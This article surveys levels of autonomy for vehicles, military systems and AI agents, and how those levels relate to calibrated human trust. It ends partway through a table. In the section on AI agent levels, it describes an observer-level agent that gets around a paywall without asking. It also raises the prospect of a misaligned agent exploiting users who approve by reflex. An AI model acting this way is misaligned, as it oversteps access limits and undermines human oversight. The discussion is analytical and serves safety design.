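# Formal levels of autonomy and trust in autonomous systems

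## What a level of autonomy is and what it means to trust a machine well

A level of autonomy is a defined step on a scale that describes how a person and a machine divide a task and the decisions within it. At the bottom the person does everything, and at the top the machine works without supervision. The levels in between differ in who monitors, who decides, who acts and who intervenes when something goes wrong. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, publishes the best-known scale, which applies to cars and has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Engineers have developed other scales for ships, aircraft, spacecraft, weapons and medical devices, and in the last few years for AI agents. Many engineers use "level of automation" to mean the same thing.

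Anyone who works with an autonomous machine, or licenses it, has to decide how far to depend on it. A driver decides whether to glance at a phone on the motorway, and a regulator decides whether to allow the car there. A level of autonomy is short and public, so both may use it as a guide to how much trust the machine deserves, but specialists disagree about whether it is a good guide. Their disagreement involves two questions that are easy to confuse, namely what a level means about a machine and what makes trust in that machine right or wrong.

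### From ten steps to four functions

Numbered levels came out of work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a human operator can control a remote undersea vehicle, especially its arms and sensors, with more or less help from a computer. Nobody could then build a vehicle that did such work reliably on its own, so the practical problem was how much to delegate. Their answer included a scale of ten ways to split a decision between operator and computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale in the shorter form that later writers usually copy, paraphrased below.

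| Step | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
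| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Steps 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the operator does not respond. Suppose the arm of an undersea vehicle is about to close a valve on a wellhead. At step 5 the computer picks the valve, displays its choice and waits for approval. If the operator is busy, the valve stays open and the job runs late. At step 6 the computer displays the same choice and starts a countdown. If the operator is busy, the valve closes when the countdown ends. The arm, sensors and software can be identical in both cases. Only the machine's authority changes, meaning what it may do without a person's consent, as distinct from what it is able to do.

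The change also alters what happens when the operator doesn't respond. An operator who ignores the display at step 5 has not relied on the computer for anything, but at step 6 the same operator has relied on it completely, perhaps without deciding to, and the computer will act on a wrong choice of valve. At step 6 the operator therefore needs much better grounds for trusting the computer before looking away, even though the computer is no more accurate.

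A single scale of this kind describes how the operator and computer settle on an action, but not who collected or interpreted the information behind it. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the ten-step scale is still used to rate the decision function.

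Two pieces of ship's equipment show why it helps to rate the functions separately. A collision-warning display tracks nearby vessels and computes how close each will pass, but the officer on watch chooses the course and steers. The display rates high on the first two functions and low on the last two. A simple autopilot, which holds whatever heading the officer sets, rates high on acting and low on nearly everything else. An officer using the display must still decide what to do, and one using the autopilot must still watch for other vessels. Confusing these duties is dangerous, yet an overall score might rate the two devices about the same.

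Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a tool for designers who have to choose which functions to automate and how far. They argue that automation changes a person's work as well as removing some of it, so the designer first asks how a proposed arrangement would affect the person's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. The designer then considers, as separate criteria, how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. A function's rating describes only how the work is arranged, so the designer still has to find out how well the machine does its part.

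### The six levels for cars

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) covers only driving. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text under the same title, numbered ISO/SAE PAS 22736. Both avoid the word "autonomous" because some people use it only for full automation and others use it for any automated feature. Three tests determine a feature's level of automation.

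The first test is who performs the "dynamic driving task", the standard's term for all the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time. Only sustained performance counts, so a car with only automatic emergency braking remains at Level 0 because the system intervenes just for a moment.

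The second test concerns fallback, the response needed when the system fails or the car leaves the conditions its system can handle. A person performing the fallback may keep driving, while a system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash, for instance on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

The third test is whether those conditions are limited. They make up the operational design domain, which covers the road types, speeds, weather, light and places for which the maker designed the feature. Only Level 5 has no limits beyond what a typically skilled human driver could manage, so a Level 5 car may still pull over and wait out a blizzard.

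| Level | SAE name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A user who stays ready to take over | Limited |
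| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A consortium of six carmakers turned these tests into a chain of yes-or-no questions, which Tellis, an engineer at Ford, set out in *CAMP Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*. The chain works well on a traffic-jam feature, which drives the car in dense motorway traffic and hands control back to the driver when the traffic clears.

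1. Does the feature keep control of steering or speed for a sustained period? It does, so it is above Level 0.
2. Does it control both at once? Yes, which rules out Level 1.
3. Must the driver supervise it in normal operation? No. The system itself watches the traffic, and that takes the feature past Level 2.
4. Does it rely on the driver to take over when it is not operating normally? Yes, and here the chain stops. The feature is Level 3.

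A fifth question, whether the feature has a limited scope, only separates Level 4 from Level 5, so it isn't needed here. ISO/SAE likewise gives a traffic-jam feature like this as an example of Level 3. The feature would have been Level 2 if the answer to the third question had been yes, and Level 4 if the answer to the fourth had been no.

Tellis illustrates how the driver's role differs between levels with the case of a lorry that sheds part of its load ahead, where the debris is outside the feature's domain. At Level 2 the driver must spot the debris, and the system need not recognise it at all. At Level 3 the system must detect that it is nearing its limits early enough to alert a person who was not watching. This alert is called a take-over request, or a "request to intervene" in J3016. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person returns to the task. At Level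 4 the system must find a safe place to stop, and it may keep control if a handover would be dangerous. Tellis concedes that an interface able to bring a Level 3 driver's attention back to the road still "requires invention".

The boundaries are strict. A car that can pull itself onto the shoulder after most failures, but not all, is still Level 3. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee behind the 2021 revision, gave Brooke and Visnic the example of a failure on a bridge that has no shoulder. She also rejected the label "Level 2-plus", which some suppliers had begun to use for their more capable products. She placed General Motors' Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, at Level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong, so the driver must keep watching. A robotaxi stuck behind a double-parked van is Level 3 if a person in a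 control room steers it past with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the car makes the manoeuvre itself.

SAE International calls its levels nominal rather than ordinal because they name different divisions of labour, and Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. It gives the example of airport shuttles, which have run at Level 4 for decades on fixed, enclosed courses. This is technically far easier than running at Level 3 on open roads among other traffic and in bad weather. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) note in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that people still treat the levels as a ranking. They add that the level depends on which features the driver has switched on at that moment, which drivers can easily miss. A driver who is using adaptive cruise control, at Level 1, moves to Level 2 by switching on continuous lane-keeping as well.

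A level also describes the role a person is supposed to play, even if the person is doing something else. Under the standard, someone asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car still counts as the user who is ready to take over. Likewise, a machine's level depends on what its maker designed it to do. SAE International adds that a level does not measure how well a system performs, and that a feature is not unsafe just because it fails to meet the definition of Level 4.

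As of December 2026, the current edition of J3016 is the one from April 2021. SAE International first issued the document in January 2014 and revised it in September 2016, in 2018 and, with ISO, in 2021. ISO/SAE PAS 22736, published in August 2021, is still in its first edition, which the British standards catalogue lists as "Current, Under Review". The two bodies began work on a successor, ISO/SAE CD TS 22736, in August 2023, and it is still a draft. The definitions above are therefore still in use but may soon change.

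### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most research on trust in machines starts from a definition that John Lee and Katrina See published in 2004. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), an overview by researchers at six universities and BMW, calls it the most widely adopted in the field. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". A person doesn't need to trust a machine if they can foresee everything it will do, or if they would lose nothing when it failed.

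Reliance is behavior, such as looking away from the road or accepting a computer's output without checking it. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. An overworked pilot may leave the autopilot on despite doubting it because there is no time to fly by hand, and a driver may trust a lane-keeping system but leave it off because they enjoy driving. Measuring trust is therefore not the same as measuring reliance, although *Trust in automated vehicles* points out that many studies use the terms interchangeably.

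Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Overtrust is more trust than the system's abilities justify, and it can lead people to use the system where it will fail. When people trust a system less than its abilities justify, which is called undertrust, they leave a capable system switched off. Raising trust as high as possible is therefore the wrong goal for a system's maker.

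Lee and See added two refinements that bear on levels. "Resolution" is how finely a person's trust varies with capability. If a person trusts a mediocre system and an excellent one about equally, resolution is poor, even if that trust is right for one of them. "Specificity" is whether trust varies between the functions of one system, or with changes in its performance from moment to moment. A driver whose trust is specific may rely on a car's cruise control but not on its lane-keeping, and may stop relying on the cruise control too when it starts to snow.

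People begin to trust or distrust a machine before they use it. *Trust in automated vehicles* separates the trust a driver brings to the first drive, which comes from temperament, the press, friends and the owner's manual, from the trust that develops during use. A published level of autonomy can directly shape the first kind, while the second depends on what happens on the road. The overview describes a 2015 experiment by Beggiato and colleagues in which fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth, and never fell substantially. System limits that they had read about but did not encounter on the road dropped out of their mental model of the system. Because the group was small and the route fixed, the result applies mainly to how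 trust settles on a familiar road, but it suggests that steady trust is not evidence of accurate trust. The overview concludes that researchers should measure a driver's experience by the range of situations encountered rather than the distance driven.

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. On the scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, which Beggiato's group used, people rate how much they agree with statements about a system, such as that it is dependable. Some researchers instead record behaviour, such as how often a driver checks the road, how long the system stays on, or how readily the driver takes up another task. Some add bodily signals such as the skin's electrical conductance, which changes with arousal. Hergeth and colleagues (2016) found that drivers who reported more trust also monitored the automation less often, so questionnaires and behavioural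 measures can agree.

A questionnaire records what people are willing to report when asked. Its score has no natural unit, so a rating of five out of seven cannot be compared with a failure rate. It can show that trust rose, or that one group trusts a machine more than another does, but not whether either group trusts it the right amount. Behaviour is closer to what causes accidents but harder to interpret, since a driver may look away out of confidence or boredom. *Trust in automated vehicles* concludes that many of the methods in use fall short on objectivity, reliability or validity, and recommends combining them. Most experiments take place in driving simulators and last about two hours per person, which leaves little time to encounter a rare failure. Whatever the method, a claim about calibration also requires measuring how well the machine performs in the situations the person faced.

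### One level, two systems

Consider two motorway features, A and B, both at Level 2. Call an "encounter" any event that calls for a response, such as a car cutting in or a lane ending. Out of every 1,000 encounters A handles 999 correctly and B handles 980. The driver of A must therefore correct the system once, and the driver of B 20 times. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any pair of systems. If a system handles a share r of n encounters, and the driver catches a share c of its failures, the number that nobody corrects is

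n × (1 − r) × (1 − c).

A driver who catches 95 percent of failures leaves one uncorrected per 1,000 encounters in B and one per 20,000 in A. A driver who catches none in A also leaves one per 1,000, so the inattentive driver of the better system is exactly as exposed as the attentive driver of the worse one. Level 2 rightly requires both drivers to supervise at all times, since nothing else in either car can catch the failures, but it does not measure how often they will have to correct one. A deserves more trust than B, yet a person who knows only that both are Level 2 must trust them equally. In Lee and See's terms, the level offers no resolution within its own category.

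Experience can fill the gap only slowly. If failures are independent, about 90 percent of A's drivers will see none in their first 100 encounters, and neither will about 13 percent of B's. Those drivers of B have the same evidence as most drivers of A. Even after 1,000 encounters, more than a third of A's drivers will never have seen their system fail, and may find it hard to believe that it can. Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation": the more advanced the system, the more depends on the person who handles its rare failures.

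A single failure rate also does not settle how far to trust B. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 encounters take place in roadworks, and that all 20 of B's failures happen there. B then handles every encounter on the open motorway but fails in half of those in roadworks. A driver who trusts it at 98 percent everywhere is slightly too wary on the open motorway and far too confident in roadworks. The operational design domain could reflect this difference, if the maker excluded roadworks from it and the driver knew, but the level number, 2, cannot.

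A system's level affects the consequences of misplaced trust. At Level 2, the driver is the only safeguard when the system misses something, so overconfidence can cause a crash. *Trust in automated vehicles* therefore argues that overtrust is the more serious danger at the lower levels, while at Levels 4 and 5, where no passenger has to take over, the main risk is less serious: people may leave a good system unused. This reasoning is sound as long as a Level 4 car brings itself to a safe stop whenever it has to, but the level shows only that its maker designed it to do so, not how well it performs.

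## The case that levels build justified trust

Supporters of autonomy levels argue that levels let people describe a machine precisely enough for others to test the description, and that a tested description is a better reason to trust the machine than an advertisement or a run of good luck. They do not claim that assigning a level makes a machine safe. Their argument has four steps, each of which rests on certain assumptions.

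1. Shared words let people state who does what. Makers, users and regulators must mean the same thing by the same word.
2. A stated role sets expectations. The statement must reach the person who will depend on the machine, and that person must understand it.
3. Somebody can check the expectations. The claim must be specific enough to turn out false, and the person checking it needs access to the machine and no stake in the answer.
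4. Passing the check justifies trust. The check must cover the behaviour that people depend on, the result must reach them, and the machine must not have changed since.

The last step sets a demanding standard. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), automation researchers consider trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust in a reliable car is not warranted if it comes from the salesman's charm, because the buyer would have trusted an unreliable car just as much. Researchers usually test for this by making a system more or less trustworthy and measuring how much people rely on it. Levels would pass this test if people who knew a machine's level relied more on trustworthy machines and less on untrustworthy ones.

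### A common vocabulary

SAE International says its levels of driving automation are meant to clarify the driver's role, settle which systems a law or standard covers, give engineers a framework for specifications, and save time with a stable shorthand. It does not list building trust as a purpose, but supporters expect trust to follow when the levels serve these more modest purposes well.

In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Wendling, the SAE committee's chair, calls the six-level standard a convention that "could be other than it is" but is at least comprehensive and coherent. She tells critics that they could not be having the argument without it. That is a good answer to people who want no standard, but it doesn't help anyone choose between this standard and a better one.

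Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, make a similar case based on the standard's first ten years. At first, they write, common terms helped engineers learn about the technology. Later editions also covered the human roles, and then fleet operations and remote assistance centres. This history shows engineers extending the vocabulary as new arrangements appeared, but it cannot show how the field would have fared without the standard.

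AI agents, meaning software that uses an AI model to take actions such as browsing the web or running code, illustrate what can happen without agreed terms. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that OpenAI's definition emphasises completing tasks independently for a person, while Anthropic's emphasises a language model that directs its own process and use of tools. They connect this ambiguity with a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, whose participants were unsure what agents could do and what their own part was. Some misjudged when they had to take over, and some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go. Misjudging a takeover can leave a failing agent unattended, and hesitation can keep people from using a helpful one, so unclear roles may produce both too much trust and too little. However, the study does not establish that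 an agreed definition would have prevented the confusion.

Machines are also hard to compare across industries without common terms. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for a shared vocabulary so that auditors can compare the autonomy agents receive in different fields.

### How drivers, carmakers and officials use the SAE levels

A stated role can set people's expectations only if they come across it. Kim and colleagues examined who uses the SAE levels and for what. Their main evidence is a three-hour workshop at a 2023 conference on vehicle interfaces, with seven volunteers living in Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and the United Kingdom. They came from universities and research institutes, a vehicle authority, a think tank, carmakers and suppliers. In groups representing users, technical professionals and policymakers, they worked out when each would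 use a taxonomy and what distinguishes one level from the next. One author coded the notes, and the team then merged the codes into themes. The researchers added examples from the press, company websites and owner's manuals. Experts represented the drivers in the workshop, so the findings about drivers are largely what specialists believe drivers do.

On this account, drivers come across the levels in the news, in carmakers' announcements and at dealerships, where a buyer can ask for Level 2 instead of listing functions. Carmakers use them in press releases, and also in early meetings to agree on roughly how ambitious a new model should be. Officials use them to explain automation to the public and to frame regulation. Kim and colleagues conclude that specialist terms make communication more efficient. This is plausible, but it rests on the judgement of informed people, since the researchers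 did not time conversations or count misunderstandings.

The study also found that professionals stop using the levels when their work becomes detailed. Development teams name the specific features they want in the car, and policymakers write rules in terms of features and requirements. The researchers also looked at owner's manuals for Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Cadillac's Super Cruise, and found that carmakers used their own product names instead of the levels. A driver may therefore hear about Level 2 while shopping for a car but never see the term in the manual that explains how to drive with the system.

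Kim and colleagues found the levels unclear to some audiences. A carmaker designing a feature and an official writing a rule may interpret the same level differently, and a buyer may expect something else. Two Level 3 systems can also differ in their functions and safety measures. People want to know what a system can do, where it works and what remains their responsibility, but a level combines these into a single number. It also gives little guidance on how a driver and a system might share control.

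The researchers propose keeping a common vocabulary but giving it two layers, as biologists do. Most people can call every small cat *Felis*, while specialists distinguish the species. Experts in driving automation would use detailed categories covering several dimensions, and the public would use a few unnumbered modes, such as manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. The researchers admit that it is difficult to produce a clearly better taxonomy. Their workshop gives reasons to try this one, but the views of seven experts cannot establish that drivers would understand it.

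### One agent at five levels

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) start from the user's role and define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. That makes autonomy a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They also separate it from "agency", which depends on what an agent's tools allow it to do. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has more autonomy and less agency than one that can access the whole web but asks before every step.

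In the example that illustrates the levels, only the user's role changes. The agent has the same model, tools and computer each time, and it gets the same request, which is to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

1. Operator. The user plans the research and does the browsing. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers code while the user charts a dataset. It acts only when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion.
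2. Collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. They divide the work, with the agent reading reports and the user analysing data, and both write in a shared document. The user can take over the agent's tasks at any time, for instance if it starts inventing references.
3. Consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, but it asks the user which literature to explore further and whether its sources look reliable. The user can pause it and request changes, but cannot take over.
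4. Approver. The agent displays its plan without asking for comments and chooses its own datasets. It comes back to the user only for things like a password or a yes to the report format it has picked.
5. Observer. The agent does everything and delivers a finished report. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off switch, and has no other control.

The agent's response to a locked article depends on the user's role. The agent reports the paywall to a collaborator, who decides whether the article is worth getting. It requests a password from an approver and skips the article if it cannot get in. With an observer, it finds its own way around the paywall without asking. The agent is equally capable in each case, but the user has progressively less chance to catch a bad decision.

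Names such as "collaborator" and "approver" make the user's duty clearer than a number does, which helps set expectations, but they cannot make anyone perform that duty. The open problems Feng and colleagues list for the fourth level include how to stop a disengaged user from approving everything without thinking. They also ask how to detect a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with the user's, that exploits this habit to get approval for risky actions. They see a limited place for the fifth level, such as in sealed test environments or on problems so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

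### Autonomy certificates

A developer's own statement that an agent will consult its user is weak evidence, so Feng and colleagues propose a certificate issued by a third party. It would give the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a specific model, prompts and tools in a specific environment. They suggest that the issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company.

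The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. This follows the safety case, in which engineers argue that a system is safe for a stated use. The third party would then run private tests. If the agent passed, its certificate would go into its metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. If it failed, the developer would have to revise the agent or the argument. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again, perhaps through a quicker process for minor changes.

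The certificate would let others rely on a limit to what the agent does alone. Safety assessors could concentrate on long-term planning in agents at the top two levels, and on how agents at the second and third levels ask collaborators and consultants for help. Developers could use the levels to decide which agents to combine, since a team made up entirely of first-level agents would wait for instructions, and a team of fifth-level agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer it. A third-level certificate could also support a safety case, because the agent would consult someone before a high-stakes action, but it would not show that the agent's answers are right. Feng and colleagues compare the certificate to those Cloudflare offers websites, which protect a visitor's connection but do not guarantee the site's content.

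The upper limit of an agent's autonomy is hard to test. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it counts as fifth-level. If not, the user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. This procedure finds the least help an agent needs to do well, but a certificate requires evidence of the most the agent will do alone. An agent that does the tasks badly on its own would fail the unaided round and be rated below the fifth level, even though nothing stops it from acting unattended.

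Rare lapses are another difficulty. If an agent certified to consult its user acts alone in one task out of 200, at random, a test of 100 tasks would miss the problem about 61 percent of the time. The assessor would need about 600 tasks for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) apply similar thinking to banks in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. They argue that customers, boards and examiners now all depend on a bank's own description of its agents, which makes trust and adoption slower than the technology warrants. Adoption has hardly been delayed, since they also report that 20,000 employees of one bank, BNY, are building agents. Their point about outsiders is stronger, because examiners can't make comparisons based on a bank's enthusiasm for its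 agents.

In their draft scheme, a bank would claim that an agent works reliably at a stated tier of autonomy, in a stated domain, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. They think one dimension isn't enough because agents can do many more things than a car can. Each part of the claim could fail a test. For example, a bank might say that a person approves every material action of its loan-processing agent. If the logs showed staff approving by reflex, the claim would be false, even if the loans were sound. The bank could merely assert its claim or validate it with its own tests, but other people would have to take its word unless a qualified outsider ran the same tests.

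Independent checks of this kind are still rare. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It found documented third-party testing for three and no information about it for 23. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent that the index placed at the top two levels, had no documented third-party testing.

The index also applies Feng's levels to real products. The researchers assigned levels from public documents, without testing the agents, and often had to give a range. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ranged from the second level to the fourth, and the researchers warn that its users may not anticipate which requests will lead to consequential actions on the web. Agents for businesses were commonly at the lower levels while staff were designing them and between the third and fifth once deployed. A certificate stating the maximum level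 would be accurate for such products, but users could not learn from it which level applies to their next request. Others are adopting the levels anyway, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them in sorting agents into risk tiers.

### Shared definitions in defence

Armed forces have another reason to want common terms, since their people must use machines from many suppliers together. Yamada and Schaefer (2025), in *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, complain that vendors call anything "autonomous", from an advanced autopilot to a fully independent system. One of their examples is an Army programme for portable munitions that can loiter, track a moving target and strike it. In most plans for using them, a person still selects the target and confirms the attack, which a commander could not know from the word "autonomous" alone.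 Yamada and Schaefer are executives at Booz Allen and Shield AI, and they declare a commercial interest in selling autonomous systems to the military. The ambiguity they describe is real, even though that interest gives them a reason to want faster adoption.

They also argue that shared definitions would help forces combine their systems. If the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps had to defend Taiwan together, their machines might be unable to communicate if each service had followed its own approach. They point to USB, the standard connector that replaced many different computer ports. The comparison supports common technical interfaces, which they also want, better than it supports levels. USB worked because manufacturers agreed on how devices exchange data and power. Two drones at the same level of autonomy still cannot share a target's position unless they use compatible messages.

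Yamada and Schaefer want to build trust by teaching operators about a system from the beginning, letting them use it early in familiar work, and giving them tools to analyse its behaviour. Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, comes closer to an argument for levels. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports her view that pilots will not trust uncrewed wingmen unless they understand exactly how the aircraft will behave in a range of circumstances, and that this requires a common lexicon. The institute's model defines levels of autonomy within each category of aircraft, and also defines levels of behaviour. Penney adds that less autonomy is sometimes better. A pilot would need the description of behaviour more than the level of autonomy, since two aircraft with the same authority to manoeuvre might turn in different directions.

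Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, want a common way to discuss military AI across services, agencies and countries. Official definitions may not be enough to achieve this. The Pentagon already has a directive that defines levels of autonomy for weapons, yet Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that different groups still use competing definitions of "autonomous weapons". The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy.

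### What the case assumes about readers

The argument applies best to professional readers. An engineer at a supplier or an official drafting a rule can check a claim against the shared definitions and has good reason to get them right. Wendling told SAE International that she expects people in the industry to read J3016 properly. She also expects competitors to expose a company that claims Level 3 for a feature that still needs the driver's attention, and warns that such a company risks serious liability.

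Wendling says the standard is not really aimed at the general public, and that "you sort of have to be a geek" to follow how its definitions fit together. SAE International nevertheless lists the media and public discourse among the areas where the standard should be useful. To gain justified trust from a level, a driver has to know which feature is on, read its level as a division of duties instead of a score, and still act on that division after an uneventful hour on the motorway. The driver also needs some idea of whether anyone has checked the maker's claim.

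SAE International produced a simplified chart for the public, and Wendling thinks it is pretty good. But she concedes that the designers found no correct way to draw one part of driving, detecting and responding to objects and events. The system takes this over from the driver at Level 3, and whether the driver may look away from the road depends on who is doing it.

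## The case that levels distort trust

Critics see problems with levels of autonomy themselves, beyond any one confusing chart. They make four independent objections, which concern what a single number leaves out, what people infer from its place in a sequence, the assumption that a machine stays at one level, and the job that a level leaves for the person. Some of these faults would make people trust a machine too much, and others too little.

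### One number for ability and authority

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two everyday meanings of "autonomous". One is self-sufficiency, the capacity to look after oneself. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as when people call a region autonomous. For a machine, these correspond closely to what it can do and what it is authorized to do. A machine may be highly capable but have little authority, or the reverse.

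NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them. A failure would have been very expensive and the agency did not fully trust the rovers' abilities, so a large team of engineers micromanaged them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They call the opposite mistake, letting a machine act freely in a situation beyond its competence, "over-trust".

A single number can mislead whether it measures authority or ability. Suppose engineers widen a rover's permissions without improving its software. The rover moves up on a scale of authority, and a manager who takes the higher number as a sign of ability will trust it more just when it has become more likely to get into trouble. If the scale measures ability instead, the number stays the same and the manager gets no warning that the rover is now allowed to act alone.

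Even a machine whose authority matches its ability can be hard to work with if people cannot tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. David Woods, who co-wrote the essay, calls this "strong silent automation". Operators have little basis for adjusting their trust in such a machine from moment to moment, and describing its ability and authority does not capture this problem.

The essay relies on examples and earlier research, not an experiment of its own, so it cannot show how often people confuse ability with authority. The objection also applies more to vague scales than to careful ones. Feng and colleagues, for instance, define an AI agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. A scale like that avoids the confusion, but only by giving no information about ability.

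### A ranking of what?

Bradshaw and colleagues also deny that levels form a consistent order, since it is often unclear whether one action is "higher" than another. Their thermostat example shows that a high level can mean little. A thermostat turns the heating on and off without consulting anyone, which would put it near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's ten steps. It works without supervision because its task is simple and a house is predictable. The same device would be useless as an outdoor sensor in an Antarctic winter.

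SAE International's six levels of driving automation are ordered by how much of the driving the system takes on, and no step up returns a task to the driver. SAE is therefore wrong to call the levels nominal, though it is right that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. Names that run from "No" to "Full" automation make it easy to mistake the order for a ranking of quality or safety.

Ranking autonomy in levels also suggests that every system should move up them. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, research sponsors come to assume that more autonomy is all they need and that a fully autonomous machine would no longer have to work with people. The US Navy, for example, hoped that more capable machines would let it run large ships with smaller crews. But automating part of a job changes the rest of it. Someone still has to set the machine's goals, watch its progress and step in, which requires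 different skills and doesn't always require fewer people. Organisations also tend to use any gain in efficiency to demand more work at a faster pace, a pattern that Woods and Erik Hollnagel named the "law of stretched systems".

The essay accepts that keeping people out makes sense for some jobs, such as parts of manufacturing. Its claim that full autonomy is "barely possible" depends on defining full autonomy as the ability to handle every task and situation. Driverless airport shuttles only have to handle their own track, and passengers have good reason to trust them there.

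### Why the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to abandon levels

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force argued that the American armed forces should use more autonomy. It found that they were neglecting proven functions, such as automatic take-off and landing or flying home when the radio link fails, partly because commanders and operators did not trust the machines to work as intended. The task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and concluded that they were making the problem worse.

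The first objection to levels is that no vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. A reconnaissance drone may follow its own route while an operator points the camera and an analyst interprets the pictures. If the link drops, the drone flies home by itself, and a pilot may then land it by hand. Several functions run at once, each with its own division of work between people and the machine, so the drone can be at more than one level at the same moment, and no single level usefully describes the whole aircraft.

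The task force also thought that planners had misread Thomas Sheridan, whose early work supplied the scale. Sheridan had offered a way to describe how a person and a computer were interacting at a given time. The armed services turned it into a development plan in which each level was a harder milestone than the last. Engineers then built whatever functions the next level required instead of asking which combination of people and machines would do the job. This produced "brittle" designs, which work well in expected conditions but fail badly outside them, and the services had to add staff to compensate. Different groups also spent time and money arguing over definitions.

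The task force said that levels damage trust in two ways. First, they lead designers to concentrate on the machine and neglect the displays and tools that let a commander confirm that it is following the mission's priorities. Commanders who cannot confirm this do not trust the machine. Second, levels encourage people to think of autonomy as contained entirely within the machine, which adds to the fear of computers taking uncontrolled action. The task force wanted commanders to understand that people supervise every machine to some degree, and that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. Both effects make people trust machines too little, whereas critics of the levels for cars mostly worry that people trust them too much.

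In place of levels, the task force proposed that designers examine every system from three sides.

The first is who decides at each echelon, or rank of command. A pilot or sensor operator controls one vehicle, a section leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the whole situation and prepares for contingencies. At each echelon, designers list the mental tasks and assign each one to a person, a computer or both. This can reveal neglected opportunities for automation. For example, commanders' staffs were still matching dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, although planning software is well suited to the job.

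Designers then consider each phase of a mission, because the best division of work changes from one phase to the next. Before launch, software can plan routes and help set limits on what the machine may do. During the mission it can watch for failures and for signs that the plan is out of date. Afterwards it can bring the vehicle home, land it and sort the data. Most of the effort so far had gone into the routine middle of the mission.

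Finally, designers consider five trade-offs that more autonomy can upset.

| Trade-off | What designers must balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best results in expected conditions, and resilience to surprises | Sudden breakdowns |
| Plans | Following a plan efficiently, and checking that it still fits | The system persists with the wrong plan |
| Impact | Central control, and control spread across units | Coordination becomes costly; people trust distant vehicles too much or too little |
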